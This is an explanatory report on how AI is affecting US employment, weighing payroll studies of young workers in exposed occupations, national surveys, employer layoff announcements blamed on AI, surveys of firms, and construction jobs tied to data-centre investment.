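Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so the Stanford researchers check whether some other difference accounts for the gap. They compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at firms with records back to 2018, then adjust for one characteristic at a time. These are their results for ages 22 to 25:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | Standard error |
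|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little AI exposure, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on software firms and consultancies. Tucker uses a different method and attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment to changes in monetary policy.

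Technology companies do not fully explain the gap either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find essentially the same result when they exclude computer occupations, and only a slightly smaller one when they exclude technology firms. This also counts against the explanation that the gap came from a 2022 change in US tax law that made software development more expensive, since that change would mainly have affected technology firms.

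Remote work is a more contested explanation. Junior employees learn less from colleagues when they work from home, which gives remote companies a reason to prefer experienced staff. Economists Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and weak junior hiring. But when the Stanford team ran nearly the same calculation on ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a smaller junior share of new hires after adjusting for remote work. The two studies define junior workers differently, one by job seniority and the other by age, which may explain some of the conflict.

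The way people use AI gives a more specific reason to suspect that it contributes to the gap. Records of conversations with Claude show in which occupations people mostly hand whole tasks to the AI (automated use) and in which it mostly assists them. Young people's employment is about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use, and the association weakens with age. Assisted use is not associated with such a decline, and among workers over 40 it is associated with slightly higher employment. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern.

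Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations also fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. But those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

### Education and earlier trends

Adjusting for education halves the gap. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, while graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. If demand for graduates has weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the unadjusted gap includes effects that AI did not cause.

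The adjustment can also remove a real effect. AI is good at applying the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so a large share of graduates may be part of what makes an occupation vulnerable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gap of 19 points to an advantage of 3 points for the exposed group, so the true gap could be zero.

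The results are mixed when the sample is split by education. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and differed little between more and less exposed jobs, which is consistent with a general problem for graduates. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, which a problem specific to graduates cannot explain.

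Employment in the two groups was also diverging before ChatGPT existed. Exposed jobs were easier to do from home, so they held up better in the pandemic. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed group, rose by about 13 percentage points from its 2018–19 level to a peak in mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, returning to its 2018–19 level by late 2022 and then dropping about 17 points below it.

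A simple reversal of the pandemic boom should have stopped at the old level, so it probably can't explain those 17 points. But measuring from the 2020 peak would nearly double the decline. The return to the old level also doesn't prove that the two groups would have grown at the same rate afterwards.

### A smaller gap in national surveys

ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, and the sample overrepresents manufacturers and workers in exposed occupations. The researchers therefore repeated their comparison in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey of households by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 2.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The gap in the ADP data over the same period was 13.2 points.

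The disagreement is concentrated in a few industries:

| Sector | Share of jobs at ages 22–25, ACS | Share, ADP | Gap, ACS | Gap, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | 21.5% | 34.0% | −21.3 points | −23.1 points |
| Education, health and public administration | 24.4% | 15.5% | +24.5 points | −7.4 points |

Both sources show exposed young workers falling far behind in the office industries. In education, health and public administration, the national survey shows them well ahead. A possible reason is that young people who would once have joined a bank or a software company now do office work in hospitals, schools and government agencies, which make up less of ADP's sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the related concern that employment may have moved to firms outside their sample, including new small businesses. If so, the ADP figures would show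 a national loss of jobs that had only moved to other employers.

Part of the difference comes from the survey's weights, which determine how much each respondent counts. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration for 2024, which altered those weights. Without them, the national gap is 4.7 points, still only about a third of the ADP figure.

### Lower pay for graduates of exposed majors

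Comparisons between occupations miss people who never enter the occupation they trained for. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper from September, includes them by starting from what people studied. It scores each college major by the jobs its graduates used to take and the tasks AI could do in those jobs. It links graduation records to employment and earnings records, so it can track computer science graduates whether they work for a software company or a restaurant.

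The main results in *Graduating into Disruption* are that, after ChatGPT's release, graduates from the most AI-exposed tenth of majors became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job soon after college and their initial earnings fell by 13%. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, reports that about half of the earnings loss came from lower pay within industries and the other half from graduates moving to different industries, mainly lower-paying ones such as restaurants and shops.

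These graduates changed jobs more often than earlier classes. The gaps narrowed as the graduates gained experience but did not close during the study period. This suggests that some took whatever work they could find and later moved to something better.

The study cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the end of the technology hiring boom, which affected many of the same majors. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) points out that earnings in the most exposed group had already weakened before ChatGPT, but still thinks it increasingly likely that AI is making early careers harder. In a Dallas Fed article, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Smith (2026) also concludes that AI has reduced demand for people in jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently.

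### No jump in graduate unemployment in summer 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) look for harm from AI in the summer, when they think it is most likely to appear. They use household survey data from June to August 2026 on people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and have left education. Unemployment in this group is normally almost 2 percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, because a new class is looking for work, so they compare summer 2026 only with earlier summers.

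Fairlie and Wu find no unusual increase. Graduate unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader measure that adds "sidelined unemployment", meaning graduates who want a job but aren't searching for one, raises the rate by nearly 2 percentage points but still shows no significant increase in 2026. They do find some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations where remote work is common.

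Recent graduates still struggled to find suitable work. The New York Fed put their unemployment rate at 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, above the national rate, and found that 42% were underemployed, meaning that their jobs don't usually require a degree. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The institute takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the main cause of the rise.

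### How the studies can disagree and still be right

Suppose a computer science graduate fails to get a programming job and becomes a shop assistant. This affects the results of three studies differently, and all three results are correct. In the ADP study, exposed occupations have one fewer young worker and, if the shop is in the sample, the comparison group has one more. In *Graduating into Disruption*, the graduate has a job but earns less. Fairlie and Wu count the graduate as employed, so the unemployment rate they measure doesn't change.

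The studies also cover different people. The largest losses in the Census paper are in the most exposed tenth of majors. If those majors produce a tenth of graduates and the rest were unaffected, a 5-point fall in their employment would lower the average for all graduates by only 0.5 points. That is hard to detect in a survey that reaches 60,000 households, few of which include a recent graduate. The ADP study includes young people without degrees, such as many customer service staff. Fairlie and Wu use young people without degrees as a comparison group, so if AI hurt both graduates and non-graduates, the difference between them could stay the same.

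*Canaries in the Coal Mine* measures change from November 2022, while Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the previous four years. Their approach is good at detecting a sudden jump in 2026, but because three of those four summers came after ChatGPT's release, it could miss part of a gradual deterioration that began in 2023.

The ADP study finds little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs, whereas the Census paper finds a 13% fall in graduates' earnings. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the ADP figure covers people who got the jobs, while the Census figure includes those who had to take other work. The ADP figure also leaves out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some exposed occupations.

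Research on individual firms shows a different pattern. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) cites research by the financial company Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs on more than 21,000 American firms. Among the firms that spent the most on AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. Growing companies may be more willing to buy AI, and they may take customers and staff from competitors. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that firms generally stop hiring juniors once they adopt AI.

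### From a relative gap to a number of jobs

If *E* exposed young workers have jobs, and that number is a fraction *g* below where it would have been at their peers' rate of growth, then there would otherwise have been *E* ÷ (1 − *g*) of them. The shortfall is the difference:

*missing jobs = E ÷ (1 − g) − E = E × g ÷ (1 − g)*

With one million exposed workers, a gap of 19% means about 235,000 jobs are missing. The 19% is a share of the roughly 1,235,000 workers there would have been, so the gap is larger than 190,000, which is 19% of the million who remain.

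Atkinson and Yamco provide figures for estimating the national number. They report that people aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labour force, or some 15.3 million people, and that the share of this age group working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Applying 15.5% to the young labour force gives about 2.4 million exposed workers. If the 15.5% is a share of everyone that age, including students who aren't looking for work, the number is somewhat higher.

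The 19% gap comes from a broader definition of exposure. In November 2022, the two most exposed groups contained 57% of ADP's workers aged 22 to 25, a share that has since fallen to about 52%. If that held nationally, there would be roughly 6 million exposed workers of that age. The shortfall varies greatly with both choices:

| Exposed young workers | Gap | Missing jobs | Share of 160 million payroll jobs |
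|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 million | 2.2%, as in the national survey to 2024 | 54,000 | 0.03% |
| 2.4 million | 9%, ADP adjusted for education | 240,000 | 0.15% |
| 2.4 million | 19%, ADP unadjusted | 560,000 | 0.35% |
| 6 million | 19%, ADP unadjusted | 1.4 million | 0.9% |

The estimate in the last row is almost certainly too high for the country as a whole, because ADP's sample overrepresents jobs exposed to AI and national surveys do not show a gap of that size. The estimate in the first row may be too low, because it stops in 2024 and the gap in the ADP data has grown since. All four estimates are also calculated as if AI caused the whole gap.

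Even if the shortfall is estimated correctly, it is not a net loss of jobs. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample in November 2022, 57 were in exposed occupations and 43 in others. By June 2026, there were about 51 in exposed occupations and 47 in others. If exposed employment had grown as fast as employment in other occupations, there would have been 63 exposed workers, so the formula gives 12 missing jobs. But the total number of young workers fell only from 100 to 98.

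Some of the growth in less exposed occupations may come from people who couldn't get exposed jobs. These moves widen the gap without changing total employment. If they accounted for all of the growth, less exposed employment would otherwise have stayed flat, and the true loss of jobs for young people would be 2 per 100 instead of 12.

Employers may also have hired older workers instead. If a law firm recruits an experienced paralegal rather than a new graduate, the graduate loses an opportunity but the firm has just as many employees. Exposed employment grew 10% among people aged 35 to 49, which is consistent with some substitution but doesn't prove it.

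The loss can also move to people these studies treat as unaffected. When a graduate takes a job in a café, someone without a degree may miss out on it. Unemployment would then rise among young non-graduates too, as the Economic Policy Institute observed, even if AI could do none of their work. A general shortage of vacancies would also raise unemployment in both groups, so the rise does not show whether AI is responsible.

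The household survey gives a rough upper limit on the direct effect on unemployment. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the share of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by 0.9 percentage points, equal to about 140,000 workers. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that if all of them had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be only 0.1 percentage points higher.

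## Checking what employers say: layoffs blamed on AI and surveys of firms

American employers blamed AI for about 142,000 planned job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, twice as many as in the previous three years together. In surveys, however, most firms say AI has not changed how many people they employ, and studies of individual companies find faster growth at those that adopt it. Employers can directly name a cause that researchers have to infer from payroll data. But executives may not know how many people they would have employed without AI, and may have reasons to prefer one explanation over another.

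### How Challenger compiles its count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month, including those by government bodies and non-profits. It counts a plan in the month the employer announces it, even if the cuts will take years. It also sorts the total by industry, state and reason.

The reason recorded for a job cut is the one the employer gives. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) notes that nobody verifies these reasons and that some announced cuts never happen. The article also adds November's AI cuts to those blamed on economic conditions to get 61% of the month's total, which makes sense only if each cut is listed under a single reason. A cut with several causes would then be counted either entirely as an AI cut or not as one at all.

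Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all announced cuts for the year to November at 692,510. The AI total to July comes from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), and Lichtenberg gives the record for May. Subtracting the published totals from one another fills in August and September:

| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Blamed on AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
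| January to July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| May alone | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| Year to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026) reports the same AI figures for October, November and the year.

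These swings are far too large to reflect how quickly AI is taking over work. The share of firms using AI rose fairly steadily in 2026, but the number of job cuts that employers blamed on it fell by 97% between May and October and then rose more than sixteenfold in a month. In December 2025, employers blamed AI for only about 140 cuts, based on the difference between Challenger's 11-month and full-year totals.

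The monthly figure depends heavily on a few large announcements. In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, citing AI as one reason. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012. Employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. The company's plan probably accounts for most of both totals. If Challenger counted all of the plan's cuts as AI cuts, they could also make up more than half of November's AI total.

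Insurers also announced 5,711 job cuts in November, their most in any month on record, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. Technology companies, which had made most of the earlier announcements blaming AI for job cuts, cut fewer jobs than in November 2025.

### Why Goldman's total is higher

Challenger has attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI since 2023. About 17,000 of these were in 2023 and 2024, 55,000 in 2025 and the rest in 2026. Excluding November 2026, the total is 193,226, while Goldman's figure for May 2023 to October 2026 is 208,000.

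Goldman's figure is about 15,000 higher than Challenger's, probably because the two judged individual announcements differently. One might treat a company's mention of "automation" as a reference to AI when the other doesn't, or they might convert a plan to cut "20% to 30%" of a workforce into different numbers of jobs. Goldman's count starts no earlier than Challenger's, so the dates can't explain the difference. The two nearly agree for October 2026, when Goldman counted about 1,200 cuts and Challenger 1,265, so the difference must come from earlier months.

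The 8% difference between the two counts matters much less than the uncertainty about what caused the cuts. Their agreement is also weak evidence that either is right about AI, because both rely on what employers announce.

Neither count confirms Goldman's separate estimate of AI's drag on employment, which Lichtenberg puts at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026. Goldman's economists modelled a net effect in the industries that AI affects, while Challenger counts planned cuts without subtracting new hiring. Challenger's AI total for 2026 averages about 12,900 a month, but because the two figures measure different things, they could be similar even if both were wrong.

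### Announced cuts and actual layoffs

In an average month of 2026, the announced job cuts blamed on AI in Challenger's count equalled 0.7% of the 1.8 million layoffs and discharges in June. In May, the record month, they equalled about 2%. Announced cuts for all reasons averaged 63,000 a month, or 3.5% of the June figure, so the count misses the vast majority of layoffs.

AI's 21% share of announced cuts shouldn't be applied to all layoffs, because large companies with office staff make many of the announcements. Layoffs nationally also include builders who finish a project and restaurant staff who lose their jobs at the end of a season. Applying the share to all layoffs would give a misleading figure of about 370,000 AI layoffs a month.

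Journalists sometimes report the planned layoffs in Challenger's count as jobs already lost. For example, Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that employers shed 75,321 jobs in November, though some of those jobs are not due to be cut until 2030.

Counts of announced layoffs can miss most of an industry's job losses. Insurers announced about 8,200 cuts between January and October 2026, but payroll data show that insurance carriers and related businesses lost 90,000 jobs in the year to October. Even allowing for the slightly different periods, the announcements account for only about a tenth of the decline. The rest must include smaller layoffs and jobs that employers left empty when people quit or retired. This comparison doesn't show how much of the decline AI caused.

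In technology, by contrast, announced cuts exceeded the net loss of jobs. Companies announced about 171,500 cuts from January to October, while publishing (including software), data processing and computer systems design lost a combined 75,000 jobs over the year. Challenger's technology sector doesn't match these industries exactly, and some of the planned cuts may not have happened yet or may affect staff abroad. Technology companies also hire while they are laying people off, so their payrolls shrink by less than the cuts they announce.

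### Why the AI count may be too high

Economists call it "AI-washing" when executives blame AI for job cuts that have another cause, such as their own mismanagement, according to *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a New York Times article republished by the Oman Observer.

The totals for 2025 and 2026 are consistent with employers relabelling some other layoffs as AI layoffs. From January to November 2026, employers blamed AI for about 88,000 more cuts than in the same months of 2025, but total announced cuts fell by 478,000. More than half of that fall came from government, after the large federal reductions of 2025, but announced cuts outside government also fell by roughly a quarter. If AI had been adding to the usual layoffs, the total should have risen unless layoffs from other causes fell sharply. That may have happened, since 2025 was an unusually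 bad year for hiring, so the totals cannot show how much relabelling took place.

The Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026) reports a quarterly survey of chief financial officers in which 57.1% of firms that were laying people off or leaving positions unfilled gave uncertain demand as a reason. The survey ran from 18 May to 5 June, at almost the same time as the record month for announced job cuts blamed on AI. Both findings can be true because a few big companies can dominate Challenger's total, while the survey gives each firm equal weight. But together they suggest that AI was not the usual reason for shrinking a workforce that spring.

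One way to judge an employer's explanation is to ask which tasks the AI now does. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* similarly notes that a plan that doesn't specify the work it will change looks much like ordinary cost-cutting. For example, an insurer that has automated its claims letters can show how many letters a clerk used to write. If an employer mentions only "an AI-driven future", it has given no evidence that the technology replaced anyone.

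Long-term plans also inflate the monthly count. Suppose a manufacturer with 50,000 production workers announces in November 2026 that it will cut 20% to 30% of those jobs by the end of 2030. That adds 10,000 to 15,000 to the November total, but the company needs to remove only about 200 to 300 jobs a month. If its workers quit at the national rate of 2.1% a month, more than 1,000 would leave each month anyway, so the company could reach its target without laying anyone off. The jobs would still disappear, but mostly after 2026, and possibly for reasons the company did not foresee when it announced the plan.

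Other companies cut staff to free up money for AI, not to have AI do the workers' jobs. Counting these cuts as jobs replaced by AI overstates displacement, but they still belong in AI's net employment effect, because without AI the companies would not have needed the money.

### Why it may be too low

Layoff announcements leave out hiring freezes, unfilled vacancies and small layoffs that attract no attention. The evidence on young workers suggests that hiring freezes and unfilled vacancies matter more than dismissals.

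Layoff counts could miss many of the jobs lost to AI, because firms can also cut jobs by hiring less. In the New York Fed's survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey, *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), 4% of service firms using AI had laid people off because of it in the previous six months, but about 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), executives at a subsample of UK firms predicted that about two-thirds of their AI-related job reductions over the next three years would come from hiring less.

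These proportions cannot be used to scale Challenger's count, because the New York survey counts a firm that hired one person fewer the same as a firm that hired 500 fewer.

Some losses happen outside the company that uses AI. In May 2026, a Texas wholesaler told the Dallas Fed that it was using AI for one-off projects that it might normally have hired outside professionals to do. If a consultant loses that work, the wholesaler has no layoff to announce and its headcount doesn't change.

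Employers may also have reasons to avoid mentioning AI. Remaining staff may refuse to help introduce software they believe will replace them, and customers may object. Leaving AI out would lower the count of layoffs attributed to it, while AI-washing raises that count, and there is no reliable estimate of how common either is.

In 2025 New York State added a question about automation to the form that larger employers must file before a mass layoff. Companies have less reason to impress a state labour department than to impress their shareholders, so their answers could be a useful check on their announcements. But employers still judge the cause themselves, and they don't file a notice when they leave a vacancy unfilled.

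### What firms report in surveys

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the results. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later, the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, and 95.7% reported no change. Answers were similar across firm sizes, but businesses in the information sector reported changes more often than others.

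These percentages probably refer only to firms that used AI. About 5% of all firms used it in the first winter, yet 5.4% of respondents reported an effect. That would be impossible if the question had covered every firm and only AI users could report an effect. About 18% of firms used AI in the second winter, so 2.0% of users would be fewer than four in every thousand American firms.

Comparing the number of firms that added jobs with the number that cut them does not show whether AI added jobs overall. If 23 out of 1,000 firms using AI each added one job and 20 each cut two, more firms would have grown than shrunk, but their combined employment would have fallen by 17 jobs.

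Yotzov and colleagues asked about the size of the effect as well as its direction. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries about the previous three years:

| Country | Firms reporting no effect on jobs | Average effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | −0.09% |
| United Kingdom | 89% | −0.14% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% |
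| Australia | 81% | +0.32% |

Yotzov and colleagues wrote in the February 2026 version of their abstract that over 80% of firms had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity. In their March revision, they put the share at about 90%.

The American answers come from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which receives about 1,000 responses a month. Its staff verify respondents' identities and do not pay them, so impostors have little reason to take part. Over the past decade, the employment growth its panel reported has closely followed growth in national private employment. This suggests the panel is fairly representative, but it doesn't show that executives correctly judge what their headcount would have been without AI.

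If the survey's American average applied to all 160 million payroll jobs, AI would have removed about 144,000 jobs in three years, or 4,000 a month. Goldman's estimate is higher, at 11,000 a month, but the survey took place before many firms adopted AI in 2026.

The survey average is also less precise than it looks. Executives chose from five categories, and the researchers gave each category a value: zero for no effect, 2.5% for an increase or decrease of up to 5%, and 7.5% for anything larger. Suppose that, of 100 firms, 89 report no effect, seven a small decrease and four a small increase:

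*average effect = (4 × 2.5% − 7 × 2.5%) ÷ 100 = −0.075%*

If the small changes were 1% each, the average would be −0.03%, a loss of about 48,000 jobs nationally. If they were 4.5%, it would be −0.135%, or 216,000 jobs. The executives would have given the same answers in either case. The survey also leaves out firms that have not yet opened, as the authors note, and can't include firms that closed because a competitor used AI better.

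Regional Federal Reserve surveys provide more recent results. In the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), 10.4% of the Texas firms using AI said it had reduced their need for workers, and 1.0% said it had increased it. Another 4.4% said they needed the same number of workers but different types. With 203 firms answering, the first two shares amount to about 21 firms and two firms. That difference is too large to be chance, but the shares could easily be several percentage points off.

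Some respondents also described tasks AI had taken over, such as basic contract review, coding, customer follow-up and entering accounts payable. Several others expected to grow without adding as many staff as before, which would mean fewer jobs than there would have been without AI.

The surveys use different questions, which explains much of the difference between their results:

| US survey | Firms covered | Fewer workers | More workers | No effect |
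|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | Probably AI users | 2.0% | 2.3% | 95.7% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | All firms | 11% combined | 11% combined | 89% |
| Dallas Fed, May 2026 | AI users in Texas | 10.4% | 1.0% | 76.4% |
| New York Fed, August 2026 | Service firms using AI | 4% laid off, 15% hired fewer | 13% hired more | – |

The Census and New York questions cover six months, whereas the Atlanta question covers three years and the Dallas question has no time limit. A firm that stopped replacing clerks in 2024 might report an effect in the Dallas survey but not in the Census one. The Dallas question is about the "need for workers", which can fall before employment does. The New York survey has separate questions about hiring more and hiring less, so a firm that recruits AI specialists while cutting back on graduates could appear in both groups.

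The New York survey does show layoffs due to AI becoming more common. The share of AI-using service firms reporting them rose from 1% in 2025 to 4% in 2026, while the share of service firms using AI rose from 40% to 61%. These figures imply that AI led to layoffs at about 2.4% of all service firms in 2026, up from 0.4% in 2025. No manufacturers reported any in either year. Most firms still made limited use of AI, and at the median service firm with AI, 17% of workers used it.

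Just over a third of service firms that used AI reported retraining staff, far more than reported layoffs. But a firm can retrain its current staff and still hire fewer new people, so this doesn't mean that employment was unaffected.

Executives expect AI to cut far more jobs than they say it has cut so far. The American firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce their employment by 1.2% over the next three years, more than ten times the loss they reported for the previous three. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs around the end of 2025 and calculated that they expected AI to reduce national employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Large companies expected to cut jobs, while smaller ones expected modest gains. A reduction of 0.4% would be about 640,000 jobs, several times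 Goldman's estimate for a full year.

Layoffs that firms expect to make because of AI should not be counted as job losses, because past predictions have been too high. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025) reports that 13% of service firms in the New York Fed's 2025 survey expected to lay people off because of AI within six months. The following August, only 4% said they had done so in the previous six months, although the two periods do not overlap exactly. HR Dive reports that the New York Fed had already warned about such predictions in 2025, because a similar share of firms had predicted layoffs a year earlier and very few had gone ahead.

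Executives can also misjudge the present. Baslandze and colleagues found that finance chiefs believed AI had raised productivity by more than their own revenue and employment figures implied. The researchers think the benefits may take time to reach revenue. Whatever the reason, executives who struggle to measure AI's effect on output will probably also struggle to measure its effect on hiring.

### Why firms that adopt AI may already be growing

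Studies that follow companies over time don't depend on executives' opinions. According to Moder and Pommer, one such study, the 2025 working paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* by Hampole and colleagues, finds that adopting AI raises employment at American firms overall, but with large differences between occupations. This is consistent with higher sales more than making up for displacement. Moder and Pommer also cite European surveys in which firms that use AI heavily are more likely to hire.

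Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) provides more recent American figures and estimates headcount from professional online profiles. Revelio Labs treats a firm as an adopter once it advertises a job for someone to integrate AI into its work. Since October 2022, adopters' headcount has grown 27% more than other firms' headcount. The difference is 31% for senior roles but only 6% for junior ones.

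These results don't show that AI caused the growth, because the adopters were already growing faster before they adopted it. If two firms each had 1,000 employees in October 2022, and one grew by 8% a year and the other by 2% for reasons unrelated to AI, the faster-growing firm would be about 24% larger by July 2026. If that firm had also advertised for an AI specialist, most of the gap that Revelio Labs found would appear without any effect from AI.

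Growing firms have money to spend on AI, are more likely to need new software, and may turn to AI because they can't recruit quickly enough. Yotzov and colleagues find that larger, more productive and higher-paying firms are more likely to use it. In their British data, firms whose productivity was rising faster in 2025 were also more likely to use it. Revelio's method also favours growing firms, because a company has to be recruiting before it can advertise for an AI specialist.

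The bias could also run the other way for some firms. A struggling company may buy AI because it needs to cut costs, and its headcount would probably have fallen anyway. Comparing each firm's growth before and after adoption helps with both problems, but only if nothing else changed at the same time. For example, a company that wins a large contract may hire 200 people and buy AI tools in the same month.

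Even a genuine gain at adopting firms may not raise total employment, because they may have taken customers from rivals that then cut staff.

Expectations about AI may also affect firms that have not adopted it. Revelio Labs suggests that some employers are already hiring fewer people for exposed jobs because of what they think AI will soon be able to do. If so, AI is lowering employment in the comparison group, which would make adopters look better even if their own employment had not changed.

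## Counting the jobs that AI investment supports

AI spending has most visibly added American jobs in construction. Goldman Sachs estimates that employment in the trades that build data centres is 319,000 above trend. The net gain is probably much smaller, because some of these electricians and pipefitters would otherwise have worked on other buildings. Finished data centres need few staff, and claims that they support millions of jobs include many that would have existed anyway.

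### Where the money goes

Annual investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP, according to Lichtenberg. That puts GDP at about $33 trillion, or about $208,000 per payroll job. Making all the extra equipment in the United States would take about 3.3 million workers if each produced the average amount. The actual number of US jobs is much lower, mainly because factories abroad make many of the chips and servers.

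When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment in the national accounts rises by $30,000. Imports rise by the same amount, and statisticians subtract them from GDP. The purchase supports American jobs only through related work, such as designing, shipping or installing the chip.

An invented project shows what this does to the number of jobs per dollar. A company spends $1 billion on a data centre, and a job means one year's work for one person who produces $208,000 of output:

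| What the company buys | Spending | Share made in the US | US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $700 million | 20% | 670 |
| Electrical and cooling equipment | $120 million | 60% | 350 |
| Construction | $130 million | 90% | 560 |
| Power connection | $50 million | 90% | 220 |
| Total | $1 billion | 37% | 1,800 |

With no imports, the project would support 4,800 jobs. If American factories made 40% of the servers instead of 20%, they would add 670 jobs, more than all the construction work provides. The shares are made up, so scaling the result up to $697 billion would not give a reliable estimate.

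Actual spending on data-centre buildings is also small compared with spending on the equipment inside them. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, cites a Census Bureau figure of nearly $60 billion for private data-centre construction, 23% more than a year earlier. That is less than a tenth of the increase in hardware investment, but most of the jobs that economists can trace to AI investment are in construction because building is local work.

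Company budgets are a poor guide to American employment. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expected to invest a combined total of about $725 billion in 2026, according to reports cited in the America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market*. That total includes data centres in other countries, and warehouses and offices that have little to do with AI.

### How Goldman gets to 319,000 jobs

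Goldman's figure is estimated from employment trends rather than counted directly. Its economists measure how much faster employment has grown since 2022 in construction trades that do a lot of data-centre work than in construction generally. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes these trades as electrical contractors, heating and cooling specialists, and firms that build utilities and commercial property.

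All of these firms also do other work. The payroll survey records that an electrical contractor hired someone, but not whether the new electrician is wiring a data centre, a hospital or a block of flats. If hospitals needed more wiring than usual, Goldman's method would count the extra electricians as data-centre workers. It would also miss data-centre workers in other trades, such as the crews who level the site.

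Goldman Sachs put the figure at 216,000 jobs in March 2026 and at 212,000 in its next published estimate, at the start of June, even though its economists thought data centres were adding about 9,000 jobs a month. By December the estimate had risen by 107,000 to 319,000. That is about 18,000 jobs a month, twice the pace the economists had given earlier. For comparison, the whole construction industry added 109,000 jobs in the year to September.

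Part of the jump may come from weakness elsewhere in construction. For example, if the exposed trades and the rest of the industry each have a million workers, and the rest of the industry cuts 5% of its staff while employment in the exposed trades stays flat, the exposed trades will be 50,000 jobs above the trend in the rest of the industry. That gap would look like a data-centre boom even though the exposed trades had added no jobs.

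As a rough check, $60 billion of construction spending divided by Goldman's 319,000 jobs is about $188,000 per job, which has to cover steel, concrete and cable as well as wages. That seems low, especially as some of the $60 billion would have been spent without AI. Spending rose again in the autumn, but the calculation still suggests that Goldman's total includes people who build power stations and grid connections, and probably some whose work has no link to AI.

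The direction of the estimate is easier to believe than its size. Sen (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market*, finds that essentially all net job growth in construction and manufacturing in 2026 came from four industries with ties to data centres and utilities. These are three construction industries (non-residential building, civil engineering and non-residential specialty trades) and one manufacturing industry (electrical equipment and appliances).

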